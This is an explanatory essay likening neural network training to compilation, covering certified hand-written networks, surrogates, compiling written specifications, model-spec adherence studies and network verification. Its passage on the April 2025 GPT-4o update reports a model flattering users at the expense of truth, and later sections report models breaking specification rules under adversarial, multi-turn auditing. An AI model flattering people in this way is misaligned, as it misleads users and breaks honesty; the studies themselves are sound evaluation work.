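The shortest-path network can't be tested on every input, because graphs can be any size. Each point in the graph holds a number that measures how close it is to the start. In every round, the network should update each point's number to the largest of its current number and each neighbour's number minus the length of the line between them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked that the weights pick the larger of two numbers for all 16.8 million pairs that can occur. Induction over the rounds then covers every graph, as induction over plus signs covered every expression in the small compiler.

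The network passed every test on graphs of up to 200 points, but the proof also shows where it fails. The start has a closeness of 4,096 and closeness can't fall below zero, so the network outputs 4,096 for every distance above 4,096. On a chain of lines of length 5, the first distance above 4,096 is 4,100, at the 820th step. Bhattacharjee and colleagues predicted that the first error would occur there, and it did.

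### Thirty new specifications

A language model might remember the Luhn rule and how to build a network for it. To test this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 30 specifications at random: ten checksums, ten tables for routing internet traffic, five calendars with invented weeks and leap years, and five tax schedules. A fresh session of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote each network. It could use Python to calculate constants from the specification, but it couldn't run the network, test it or search for weights, and its first submission was final.

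All of the 30 submissions were certifiably exact except the five tax schedules. When run in one fixed way, these came within $0.11 of the true tax at every whole dollar up to $2 million, meeting the $1 limit set beforehand, but none was exact to the cent. A smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, passed 23 of the 30 under the same rules, and 25 when it was given more reasoning time and could run its code to find Python errors.

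Memory of particular networks can't explain these results, because the random tables were new. The results don't show that a language model could do this for an unfamiliar kind of task, because the 30 specifications came from four well-known families and the instructions hinted at one useful construction.

### Training the same networks on examples

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained the same architectures with gradient descent. They tried several step sizes, with and without weight decay, and for most tasks a version four times as wide, then trained the best configuration three times. The written networks scored 100% on all the tests below (the weekday network after its repair):

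| Test | Training data | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Luhn checksum | 10.2 million card numbers | 49.3–51.0% |
| Weekdays in other centuries, one-hot inputs | Dates from 1900 to 2099 | 6.7–15.4% |
| Roman numerals from 1,000 up | Numerals from 1 to 999 | 0% |
| Distances in 30 × 30 mazes | Mazes up to 10 × 10 | 0.005–0.15% |
| Finding check in chess | 20,000 positions | 88.9–89.1% |
| Routing internet traffic | 3,000 packets | 98.2–98.5% |
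| Checking a completed Sudoku | Freshly generated grids | 100% |

Guessing would score 50% on the Luhn test and about 14% on weekdays. So the trained network had learned nothing about a rule that can be stated in three sentences, even after ten million examples.

The Sudoku result is a reason to interpret such failures cautiously. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had claimed that gradient descent couldn't find this rule, but they withdrew the claim after every run found it with better settings and longer training. In the trial runs used to choose settings, the best score had been only 60%. Some of the other low scores may also come from the training recipe.

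### Two limits on learning from examples

For two of the failures, Bhattacharjee and colleagues have theorems that go some way towards an explanation.

One theorem is about missing data. The weekday network has a separate input for each possible century. In dates from 1900 to 2099, the inputs for the other six centuries are always 0, so the weights on them never affect the training loss, like v in the two-weight network. These weights keep their random starting values or shrink by a factor that doesn't depend on the data, and adding more dates from the same two centuries can't change that. Bhattacharjee and colleagues confirmed this in a trained network, where these weights hadn't changed at all.

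The one-hot code might have caused this, so they also tried giving the century as a single number, which does vary in the training data. Accuracy on other centuries was even lower, at 0.6% to 2.9%. The second half of the theorem covers pairs of functions that differ only outside the training data, such as y = x and y = min(x, 10), and quantifies the error. Suppose two tax schedules are identical up to $600,000, after which one charges 35% and the other 37%. At $1.6 million, they differ by $20,000. Training on incomes up to $500,000 produces the same network under either schedule, so for at least one of them the network must be wrong by $10,000 or more on average at that income.

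The Luhn failure needs a different explanation, since the training data covers every digit in every position. Suppose someone knows 15 of the 16 digits of a random card number. Exactly one of the ten possible values for the missing digit makes the number valid, so the chance that it is valid is 1 in 10, the same as before they knew any digits. So no group of fewer than 16 digits gives any clue about whether the number is valid. Gradient descent usually makes progress by finding and combining partial clues, which this task doesn't provide.

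The theorem quantifies this for Luhn and similar checksums that double a different selection of digits. If two of these checksums treat k positions differently but at least one the same, the correlation between their answers is 0.05 × 0.2ᵏ, on a scale where a checksum's correlation with itself is 0.09. For k = 5, the correlation is 0.000016. The gradients are therefore nearly the same whichever of these checksums produced the labels, so they contain almost no information about which one to learn.

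The theorem doesn't quite prove that gradient descent must fail on Luhn, because it concerns a family of checksums and uniformly random digits, while the main experiment used one checksum and a balanced mix of valid and invalid numbers. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the experiment with uniformly random digits, the network still did no better than chance.

They have no theorem for the other failures, which they sort into three classes:

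- **Unfamiliar combinations.** The numerals up to 999 do include the letter M, in CM for 900, so its weights receive training. But M never comes first, and the network can't cope when it does.
- **Errors that build up.** The wider maze network gets about 99% of distances right in mazes of the size it trained on, but almost none in larger ones.
- **Too little data or a poor recipe.** The chess and routing networks belong here. With ten to a hundred times more data, an earlier routing network reached 100%.

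### What tests miss and certificates allow

Testing a written network on random inputs, instead of certifying it, can miss errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took four certified networks and made 200 random changes to each, altering one weight at a time. Of these 800 changes, 567 made the network wrong on at least one input. A test on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of the 567, or 7.4%, while the certifiers gave a definite verdict on every change.

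Random tests caught every harmful change to a network that does 8-bit arithmetic, but missed 18% of those to the routing network, where one faulty route affects only a small share of addresses. If 20,000 random tests find no errors, the 3/n rule supports an upper bound of 0.015% on the error rate. Since there are about 4.3 billion addresses, roughly 640,000 of them could still be wrong.

The comparison with gradient descent is uneven, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge. The language model reads the specification, while gradient descent gets only examples. A programmer given the ten million card numbers and no rule might have struggled too. The comparison is still useful for judging the compiler analogy, because a compiler also reads its source. The written and trained Luhn networks have the same architecture, so a correct setting of the weights exists for both. The language model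 produced one from the rule, but gradient descent didn't find one from the examples.

A certificate also doesn't show that the specification is correct. If the specification uses last year's tax schedule, the certifier will approve a network that follows it, much as CompCert faithfully compiles `x - y` even if the programmer meant something else. And because the specification is in plain language, somebody has to restate it as a formal rule before a certifier can use it, which is easy for a checksum.

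All the certified networks are small, with fewer than 200,000 weights, and none is a transformer. Their tasks all have exact rules that a programmer could write in a few lines of ordinary code. Bhattacharjee and colleagues admit that writing the code would usually be simpler. They suggest using written networks on hardware that runs only networks, or as exact parts inside a larger learned model.

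## Training a network from a program or a written specification

A language model wrote the weights of the Luhn network directly from the rule, but so far this works only for small networks and exact tasks. People usually train a network from the source text instead, which may be a program, a paragraph of plain English, or a long document on how an AI assistant should behave. They can then compare the text with what the trained network does to measure how much of it the network learned.

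| Source text | What training works from | How to find the right output for a new input |
|---|---|---|
| A program | The program's outputs on sample inputs | Run the program |
| A description of one function | Examples that larger models write | Read the description and judge |
| A specification for an assistant | Scores from a grader model that has the text | Read the specification and judge, though it may not settle the matter |

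In each of these cases, something that can already apply the text (the program, a teacher model or a grader) produces examples or scores, and gradient descent fits the network to those rather than translating the text directly.

### A network that imitates a simulator

A neural surrogate is a network that imitates a program. *Programming with Neural Surrogates of Programs* (Renda, Ding and Carbin, 2021) uses the term "surrogate compilation" for cases where programmers give users the network instead of the program, usually because the network runs faster.

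The example is llvm-mca, a simulator of about 10,000 lines that belongs to the same LLVM project as Clang. It takes a basic block, which is a run of machine instructions with no jumps or loops, and predicts how many clock cycles a given processor will need to run the block a fixed number of times. It does this by moving each instruction through a simplified model of the processor, in which instructions wait until their inputs are ready and the hardware they need is free.

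Renda and colleagues ran llvm-mca on BHive, a collection of basic blocks from real programs, and trained a version of BERT to predict the simulator's output from the text of the instructions. They tried networks of several sizes and looked for the smallest that met this requirement, where p is the simulator and s the surrogate:

average over the blocks x in BHive of |s(x) − p(x)| / p(x) ≤ 10%

The chosen network had an average error of 9.1%. It processed 2,820 blocks per second, 1.6 times as many as the 1,742 that llvm-mca processed on the same machine.

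The requirement is a weaker version of what they call the ideal surrogate:

s(x) = p(x) for every input x

For a program with one definite output per input, semantic preservation means that the network gives the same output as the program on every input. The weaker version requires only a small average error over a dataset. Averaging gives up more than allowing a small error on each input would. An average error of 9.1% could mean that every prediction is off by 9.1%, or that nine in ten are exact and the tenth is off by 91%.

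Still, unlike the pump network, a surrogate has a right answer for inputs outside the training data. If someone writes a block unlike anything in BHive, they can run llvm-mca on it and see how far off the surrogate is. But programmers can't try every block or be sure that the blocks they trained on resemble the ones users will send, and Renda and colleagues acknowledge that networks are poor at extrapolating. They suggest that these problems may be easier to handle for surrogates than for other networks, since the original program is still available.

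A network may have to learn from examples even facts that are obvious from a program's text. For example, a program that calculates the area of a shape gives the same answer wherever the shape is. If the network's design doesn't ensure that the network does the same, programmers have to add shifted copies of the shapes to the training data.

The 9.1% error is acceptable for this surrogate because llvm-mca is itself an approximation. Its predictions differ from timings on a real Intel Haswell processor by 25.0% on average, and the surrogate's differ by 27.1%, so users lose little accuracy in exchange for the extra speed. Renda and colleagues then trained the surrogate further on the real timings, which cut its error to as little as half the simulator's. This made the network better at predicting real timings, but it no longer does what llvm-mca does.

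They also used a surrogate to tune the simulator, llvm-mca, without giving the surrogate to users. The simulator has 11,265 settings that describe a processor, and gradient descent can't tune them directly because llvm-mca has no usable gradients. So they trained a surrogate that takes the settings as an extra input, tuned the settings on the surrogate and put the results back into llvm-mca. The simulator's error fell from 25.0% to 23.7%. Users still run the original program, so the surrogate's mistakes can make the results less accurate but can't change what the code means.

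### Starting from the program's text

Surrogate compilation needs only a program's inputs and outputs, so nobody had to read llvm-mca's source code. The method would work just as well on a binary whose source code was lost.

In *Learning to Compile Programs to Neural Networks*, Weber, Michel and colleagues (2024) built a system that takes a program's text as input. It is a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. They trained it on tens of thousands of short C functions that do arithmetic. For each function, the hypernetwork generated weights for a small network, which then ran on sample inputs. Gradient descent adjusted the hypernetwork to reduce the small network's errors.

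The weights it proposes from the text of a new function are only a starting point, and programmers then train the small network on the function's inputs and outputs as usual. With the same amount of data, the error was 1.9 to 9.5 times lower than for networks that started from random weights, and training reached a target error in 4.3 to 7.3 times fewer passes through the data.

Weber and colleagues use `add`, which sums two numbers x and y that can have fractional parts, as one of their illustrations. Their small networks have nine inputs, two layers of four neurons and one output, for a total of 65 adjustable numbers, and no realistic setting of those numbers can match `add` on every input. Each neuron in the second layer produces a value between 0 and 1, and the network's output is a weighted sum of these four values plus a constant. Once the weights are set, the output therefore has a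 maximum, which x + y can exceed. The semantics of C can be used to calculate the network's exact error on those inputs, but not to correct it.

### Compiling a paragraph of English

Often there is no program to imitate. Someone may want to pick out the emails that need immediate attention, for instance, without being able to write down rules for it. Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026), in *Program-as-Weights*, call such tasks fuzzy functions. Their system turns a written description of one into a file that people can save, share and run like other software:

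1. A language model with 4 billion weights rewrites the description more clearly and adds a few examples.
2. A second model of the same size, which Zhang and colleagues trained for this purpose, reads both versions and produces about 38.5 million extra weights in the form of a LoRA adapter.
3. A much smaller model, with 0.6 billion weights of its own, loads the adapter. For each input, it receives the rewritten description along with the input and produces the output.

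They call the second model the compiler and the small one the interpreter. When the description is "classify if this is urgent" and the message is "Need your signature by EOD!", the interpreter should answer "urgent".

Zhang and colleagues used gradient descent to train the compiler on FuzzyBench, a set of 10 million examples. Each example has a description, an input and the desired output, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote all three. Compiling a new function requires no further gradient descent.

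On descriptions that were not in the training data, the system's output exactly matched the reference answer 73.78% of the time. The same small model without an adapter scored 9.84%. Qwen3-32B, which has over 50 times as many weights, scored 68.70% when given the description as a prompt. On 1,618 descriptions from the system's users, the system and Qwen3-32B scored about the same, at 50.68% and 51.85%.

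The reference answers come from GPT-5.2, so these figures measure agreement with GPT-5.2's interpretation of each description. Zhang and colleagues dropped test cases on which a second model gave a different answer. They also had people answer 100 random test examples from the original descriptions, and 92 of the answers matched. That suggests the reference answers are mostly sensible, but a person following the description could still be marked wrong about one time in twelve. This problem doesn't arise with llvm-mca, because the correct answer is by definition what the program outputs.

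Unlike a C compiler, which rejects a misspelt keyword, the system is expected to infer what the writer meant. When Zhang and colleagues filled descriptions with typos, grammatical errors and ambiguities, accuracy fell by only 3.7 points. Much of this tolerance comes from the first model, which cleans up the description before the interpreter receives it.

A language model could instead turn the description into ordinary Python, which people could read. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 100 descriptions with four tests each. For 33 of them, the Python failed all four tests, and on those 132 tests their own system scored 63.6%. The comparison covers only cases where the Python failed, but it supports their claim that some functions are hard to write as explicit rules.

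### A minute of gradient descent

Deng, Nie and Shieber (2026), in *Compile by Training*, keep the same kind of file and add a round of training for each new function. This is the closest anyone has come to the literal picture of training as a compiler, with a written source at one end and a runnable file at the other:

1. A developer writes a description of the function.
2. Two larger "teacher" models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, write 2,400 different inputs with the outputs they take to be correct. Software discards any batch that is incomplete or badly formatted.
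3. The fast compiler from *Program-as-Weights* supplies a first version of the adapter.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the adapter for 100 steps, to make the teachers' outputs more probable.
5. The system packs the adapter and the rewritten description into a file, which runs without the teachers.

The loss in step 4 is −ln p, as in pretraining, but on the teachers' examples instead of text from the web. One description asks for the identifiers of papers from links that contain "/pdf/", ignoring links that contain "/abs/". A teacher's example for it has one link of each kind as input and a single identifier as output. The instruction to ignore some links thus reaches the adapter as an example in which something is missing. (The interpreter also gets the rewritten description every time it runs, so part of the program remains text.)

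Deng and colleagues tested this on descriptions for which the fast compiler had produced no exact matches:

| | Fast compiler | Compile by training |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs judged correct | 22.4% | 83.6% |
| Time to compile | 3.5 seconds | 50.9 seconds |

GPT-5.5 judged the outputs and accepted differences in formatting, which is why the fast compiler could score above zero. It agreed with Deng and colleagues' own labels on 97.7% of 128 outputs. GPT-5.5 was also one of the teachers, so if it misread a description when writing examples, it could have misread it again when judging, although it had a reference answer. The gap between the two methods would probably be smaller on ordinary descriptions, because this test set consists of the fast compiler's failures.

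The choice of teacher had a large effect, unlike the choice between two correct C compilers. In a separate comparison using the same descriptions and number of examples, the score was 74.6% when GPT-5.4-mini wrote all the examples and 85.1% when GPT-5.5 wrote a third of them.

Deng and colleagues warn that the examples may contain the teachers' errors, and that applications which need guaranteed correctness should check the outputs or leave ordinary code in control. In one of their demonstrations, users type instructions such as "jump twice, then dance" for a 3D character, and the network turns them into a short program in a small action language. Code in the browser checks that program before the character moves. This check can catch an invalid program, but not a valid one that specifies the wrong actions. The network produced the expected actions for 43 of 44 test instructions.

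### The Model Spec as source code

For a whole assistant, the source text has to cover almost anything a user might ask. In 2024, OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the company's "formal framework for model behavior".

Sean Grove, who worked on alignment research at OpenAI, argues in *The New Code* (2025) that written specifications should be treated as source code. He notes that people who program by prompting a language model keep the code it produces and throw the prompt away, which he compares to shredding the source and carefully storing the binary. He regards the specification as the original and the code as a lossy version of what the programmer wanted, much as a binary lacks the source code's comments and variable names. A programmer can compile one C program for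 several kinds of processor, and Grove expects that a good enough specification could likewise yield code in several languages, documentation and even a podcast.

Grove's main example is the Model Spec, a set of text files with a public history of changes. People in law, policy or product design can edit it as easily as engineers. Each clause has an identifier that leads to a file of difficult prompts for it. Grove compares these prompts to unit tests, the small tests that programmers attach to each part of a program. He also imagines tools that would flag ambiguous wording, or block publication when two departments' specifications conflict.

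A written specification is a better candidate for source code than the dataset in Karpathy's 2017 version of the analogy. Machine learning researchers struggled to guess what 150 training examples would do to a model, but anyone can read a clause against flattering users and know roughly how the model should behave. The clause also exists independently of the weights, so people can use it to judge that a model is wrong.

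Grove also calls the US Constitution a national model specification, with judges as graders. When the text doesn't clearly cover a case, a court decides how the law applies, and the decision becomes a precedent, which he likens to an input-output pair that clarifies the text. This is a fair description of law, but it counts against the compiler analogy, because a text that needs a ruling to establish how it applies doesn't have the settled meaning of a C program.

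### How the text gets into the weights

Deliberative alignment, a training method that OpenAI researchers published in 2024, corresponds to compiling. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes its first stage. Developers show a reasoning model the specification along with morally difficult requests, and ask it to think about how the specification applies to each. Another model picks the best reasoning, and the developers train the final model on it.

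Grove describes the loop that follows:

1. The model in training receives a difficult prompt and writes an answer.
2. A grader model receives the prompt, the answer and the policy, and scores how well the answer follows the policy.
3. Training changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

After many rounds, the model should follow the policy without having it in the prompt. Grove compares this to muscle memory. Developers could instead include the whole policy in every conversation. Grove says this works to some extent, but it uses computation that could go towards the user's problem.

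In symbols, the loop looks for weights w that make this number large:

J(w) = average of g(x, y, S)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer from the model with weights w, S is the specification and g is the grader's score. S appears only inside g. If the grader's scores rest on a wrong interpretation of a clause, training fits the network to that interpretation. If no prompt involves a clause, changing that clause doesn't change J(w), and the model's behaviour where that clause applies depends on the first stage and on what carries over from other clauses. Surrogate compilation has the same structure, but the right answers are the output of the program being copied, llvm-mca, so they can't contain a misinterpretation of it.

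Astral Codex Ten uses a story about the occultist Aleister Crowley to explain why training one AI model with another's judgement need not be circular. Crowley wanted to stop using the word "I" and cut himself with a razor whenever he said it. The method worked because he could already tell when he had said the word and only had to change his behaviour. Similarly, a model that can pass university mathematics tests can presumably understand a list of rules, and training has to make it act on them.

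This is a good answer when everyone would apply the rule the same way, as with a rule about the word "I". It helps less with a rule such as one against being preachy, because the grader may judge preachiness differently from the people who wrote the rule. Astral Codex Ten notes that the trained model scored only about 95% even on a benchmark of fairly standard requests.

### The flattery bug

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it extremely sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of the truth. In one of Grove's examples, a user complains about this, and the model praises the user's insight.

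The Model Spec already contained a section against sycophancy, on the grounds that flattery feels good in the short term but is bad for people in the long term. OpenAI withdrew the update. Grove concludes that if the specification records what the company agreed on and the model does something else, "then this must be a bug".

The Model Spec was useful here because it set a standard by which people could judge the model, and the model failed it. Without the text, people could reasonably have suspected that OpenAI wanted a flattering product, and the company could have offered only its word that it didn't. But the Model Spec didn't stop OpenAI from training and releasing a flattering model.

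Programmers can tell a compiler bug from an error in a C program because they know which file is the source. When GCC produced code that treated 1 as greater than 255, its developers could look for the faulty rule in the compiler. The source is less clear in training. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI attributed the sycophancy of a model update to weighting its feedback signals wrongly. Gradient descent may still have raised the combined score as intended. If the Model Spec is the source, the update was a miscompilation, but if the feedback signals are the source, training may have translated them correctly and the error was in the signals' weighting.

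### How closely models follow the documents

OpenAI doesn't present the Model Spec as a full account of what its models do. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which describes the company's tests of its own models, calls the document a "north star" and says that OpenAI keeps refining its systems to bring them closer to it. The Model Spec is a genuine specification, since people correct the models to fit it. But training differs from compilation here, because programmers don't expect a binary to approach its source gradually over several releases.

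Outside researchers have measured the remaining distance. Ahmed and colleagues started from a modest requirement: a company's model should follow the company's own document, at least in the opinion of that same model. They had GPT-4.1 write test prompts for every statement in three documents, and kept 20 per statement. Models from each company then answered the prompts for their own company's document and judged their own answers:

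| Document | Statements | Prompts | Answers judged compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 constitution | 49 | 980 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI's Model Spec (2025 version) | 46 | 920 | 75.9% |
| Google's rules for Sparrow | 23 | 460 | 64% |

Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts that would draw out both good and bad answers, so these figures don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use. The Google figure is the least informative because the company's researchers wrote those rules in 2022 for Sparrow, an earlier chatbot, not for the Gemini models tested.

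Some failures come from the wording of the specification. Under one clause in the Model Spec, the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm, but also keep to generic safety advice and admit that it lacks expertise. In one test, several models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges counted this as a violation. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the clause. The mistake would clearly be in the source if the specification were a C program, but it is less clear whether the models broke the English rule or read it sensibly, because English has no fixed semantics that determines when a sentence's purpose outweighs its wording.

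Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, went looking for such weak points. They drew pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as honesty or efficiency, and had language models write over 410,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user has to speak to a board in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered the requests, five of them from OpenAI. Three judges from different companies then compared the OpenAI models' answers with the full Model Spec and decided by majority, on samples of 1,000 requests:

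| | Random requests | Requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly |
|---|---|---|
| All five models complied | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one didn't | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| None complied | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Answers that the judges found ambiguous count as noncompliant. When five models give different answers and none is acceptable, perhaps no answer would be, and the researchers did find contradictory clauses in such cases. They also found the opposite problem, where the judges accepted all of the models' very different answers.

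Csmith's developers also looked for disagreements between compilers, but each one they found meant a compiler was wrong. If models that are supposed to follow the same specification disagree, the fault may be in the specification.

The three judges also often disagreed. Any two of them gave the same verdict about 70% of the time, and the three scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same clauses. A grader in deliberative alignment has essentially the same task as these judges, so two developers who started with the same document but used different graders could end up with noticeably different assistants.

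### Whether the text makes the difference

If training translated a specification, a model should follow its own company's document better than other companies' models do. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested this in November 2026 with the Model Spec of December 2025 and Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which mostly explains reasons instead of listing rules. They extracted individual obligations from both documents and wrote four prompts for each obligation, from a direct request to one that pushes the model to break the rule. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the answers.

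GPT-4o broke a hard constraint, a rule with a word like "must", in OpenAI's Model Spec on 58 of 160 prompts, or 36.2%. Claude Sonnet broke one in Anthropic's own document on 3 of 87 prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on none of 88. On the Model Spec, which Anthropic didn't write, the two Claude models had rates of 19.5% and 19.1%, both lower than GPT-4o's.

GPT-4o has an excuse, since the version in the test is 16 months older than the text. Rhodes and Singer therefore added GPT-5.5, which came out four months after it. On a matched set of prompts from the Model Spec, these were the rates of hard-constraint violations:

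| Model | Violations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% |
| The two Claude models | 22.0% and 23.2% |

The exact percentages are not very reliable. When Rhodes and Singer had two other models rejudge a sample of the answers, GPT-4o's rate was 22.5% with one and 42.5% with the other. Their extraction step also tended to drop qualifications from the rules, which made violations look more common. But the ranking of the models hardly changed with the judge.

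Every model did better on Anthropic's constitution than on OpenAI's Model Spec, including Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B. Rhodes and Singer used Llama and two other models unconnected with either company to estimate how much easier the constitution is. After they adjusted for that, the advantage of a model on its own company's document was 3.8 points for Haiku, 2.5 for Sonnet and −2.7 for GPT-4o, none of which was statistically distinguishable from zero.

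This fits poorly with the idea that training compiles the document into the model. A binary implements its own source code and has no particular tendency to implement someone else's. The most likely explanation is that the two documents mostly require the same things, such as honesty and care with dangerous requests, and that some models are better at these things in general. The estimates are too rough to rule out a small effect of the text itself.

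Another test from 2026 was more favourable to Anthropic's training. An AI auditor held hostile conversations of up to 30 turns around 205 points in the constitution. Claude Sonnet 4 violated the constitution in 15.0% of the conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 7.3% and Sonnet 4.6 in 2.0%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in 15.0%. But Anthropic published this constitution only after releasing Sonnet 4.5, so at least the drop from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 may be due more to better training in general, or to earlier drafts, than to the finished document.

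Arbitrary rules are better evidence of whether a specification shaped a model than rules that any decent assistant would follow. OpenAI's Model Spec asks for refusals of about one sentence, with a brief apology and no preaching. Ahmed and colleagues found that OpenAI's models did well on this clause and that most others did badly, including Claude models that followed the rest of the Model Spec better. This suggests that the text influenced the weights. But OpenAI's models may already have refused briefly, and its staff may have written down the habit and only later used it as a rule.

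GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes evidence about how a model behaves from evidence about how its developers trained it, and finds significant gaps in what is available. Behavioural tests alone can't establish what the specification contributed to a model's behaviour. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with a clause and once without it, and compare the results. For the largest models, only the companies that build them can run this test.

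## Checking the finished network instead of trusting the process that made it

A defender of the compiler analogy can concede that training translates specifications poorly and still keep the conclusion. People can govern a product without trusting the process that made it, as long as they can check the product. A jeweller can test whether a ring is gold without knowing who made it. Compiler engineers sometimes check a program this way too, even when it came from a random search they don't trust.

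### Checking one translation at a time

CompCert's developers proved their compiler correct once, for every program. Translation validation instead checks the compiler's output after each run, so the compiler itself needs no such proof. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) describes a separate program, the validator, that compares the source program with the compiled code. If the validator can't establish that they match, the user gets an error message, or keeps the earlier code if the step was only an optimization.

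For the `add` function, a validator can turn the source into the formula x + y and the compiled `lea` instruction into a formula for the number it leaves in `eax`. A solver then looks for inputs on which the two formulas differ. If Clang had mistakenly produced a subtraction, the solver would find such inputs, for example x = 0 and y = 1. If the solver proves that there are none, the translation is right for every pair of inputs. Testing all 2⁶⁴ pairs at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years.

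The guarantee then depends on the validator instead of the compiler. If someone proves that the validator never accepts a wrong translation, users get as strong a guarantee as they would from a compiler proved correct. Proving the validator takes less work when it is smaller and simpler than the compiler.

The method has limits. *Gauntlet* (2020) points out that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of C programs, whether the two are equivalent. Loops are a common difficulty, and engineers often have to supply hints about them by hand. Automatic methods sometimes reject correct translations, and do so more often than compiler developers will tolerate. Still, Rose and Bansal (2024), in *Modeling Dynamic (De)Allocations of Local Memory for Translation Validation*, checked C procedures of up to about 100 lines against 200 or so optimised instructions, without help from the compiler.

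### Random search with an exact check

Superoptimisation is the search for the fastest instructions that do the same job as a given piece of code. Early systems tried every short sequence in turn, which soon became impractical. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, used random search instead. Their program, STOKE, starts from a compiled piece of code, the target, and works roughly like this:

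1. It runs the target on 32 random inputs and records the outputs as tests.
2. It makes a random change to a candidate program, such as swapping two instructions or replacing one.
3. It scores the candidate by how many bits of its output are wrong on the tests and, in a later phase, by how slow it is likely to be.
4. It keeps any change that improves the score. It also keeps some changes that make the score worse, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
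5. When a candidate passes every test, a solver checks whether it matches the target on all inputs. If it doesn't, the solver's counterexample becomes a new test.

Steps 2 to 4 look a lot like training, because the search can begin with randomly chosen instructions and makes small changes to improve a score on examples. On a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, STOKE found code 1.6 times as fast as GCC's best and slightly faster than an expert's hand-written version. GCC's code did four multiplications and combined the results, while STOKE's used a single instruction for the whole multiplication.

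Nobody wrote that code, and the process that found it had no understanding of multiplication. But the target defines what the code should do, and the solver proved that the code does it. So coming from a blind search doesn't prove that a system is ungoverned. This helps defenders of the analogy, because a common objection to it is that training is only a search.

Step 5 makes the difference. Schkufza and colleagues describe a function that rounds a number up to the next power of two, so that 5 becomes 8. In binary, a power of two has a single 1 and the rest 0s, so a program that always returns zero gets one bit wrong per test. With 32 tests and 64-bit outputs, it would get 2,016 of 2,048 bits right, or 98.4%. They call such a program "almost correct" and "completely wrong". A training run with that score might well be judged a success.

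STOKE needs tests as well as a solver, because the solver could check fewer than 100 candidates per second, compared with almost 500,000 test runs per second. Its exact check also worked only for code without loops. Most importantly, the check needs a target to compare against. A network that imitates a simulator has one, but most networks don't, so people who check networks usually prove something weaker than equivalence.

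### Proving a property for every input in a region

A neural network verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property of the output. It tries either to prove that the property holds for every input in the set or to find a counterexample.

The pump network from earlier, y = wx − v·max(x − 10, 0), is small enough to verify by hand. Its max(x − 10, 0) term is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), the most common building block in the networks that verifiers handle. Suppose w = 1 and v = 1, operators can request any flow x from 0 to 20, and the pipe bursts if the delivered flow y exceeds 12. Verifying the network means proving that y is at most 12 for every x in that range.

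The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, carries a range through each step of the calculation:

- x lies between 0 and 20.
- x − 10 lies between −10 and 10, so the ReLU lies between 0 and 10.
- y is x minus the ReLU, so it lies between 0 − 10 = −10 and 20 − 0 = 20.

The upper bound of 20 is above 12, so this proves nothing. The bound is true but loose. The output could reach 20 only if x were 20 while the ReLU was 0, and that can't happen because the ReLU depends on x.

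Better methods track such dependencies and split the problem into cases. For x up to 10, the ReLU is 0 and y = x, which is at most 10. For x above 10, the ReLU is x − 10, so y = x − (x − 10) = 10. The output never exceeds 10 in either case, which proves the property for every value of x between 0 and 20.

Training on examples from 0 to 10 left v at its random starting value. The verifier can tell some of the resulting networks apart:

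| v | Verifier's result | Output at x = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Counterexample, such as x = 15 | 20 |
| 1 | Proved | 10 |
| 2 | Proved | 0 |

Training loss, however low, could not provide this guarantee. But the verifier also accepts v = 2, even though the pump then delivers nothing when an operator asks for 20. The property sets only an upper limit, so proving it does not rule out that fault.

Loose bounds get looser as networks get deeper. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) computed bounds for digit-recognition networks, using plain intervals for some intermediate steps to save memory. In a two-layer network, the final bounds matched those of a better method to within a ten-millionth. In a six-layer network, they differed by more than 700. Splitting into cases avoids this problem, but each ReLU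 can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs could have 2³⁰⁰ cases. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in general, and no known method is fast on every network.

### How far verifiers reach

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the latest results. These are some of the networks involved:

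| Network | Weights | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | Two safety conditions hold in every state within stated limits |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice meets a condition whenever the five inputs lie in given ranges |
| Wear of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | For example, the predicted remaining life stays in an expected range |
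| Small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing each pixel by up to 1/255 doesn't change the label |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changing selected pixels slightly doesn't change the label |

The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Verifiers have made progress on the collision-avoidance problems, which originally took between seconds and days each, with some runs never finishing. The organisers now allow 116 seconds.

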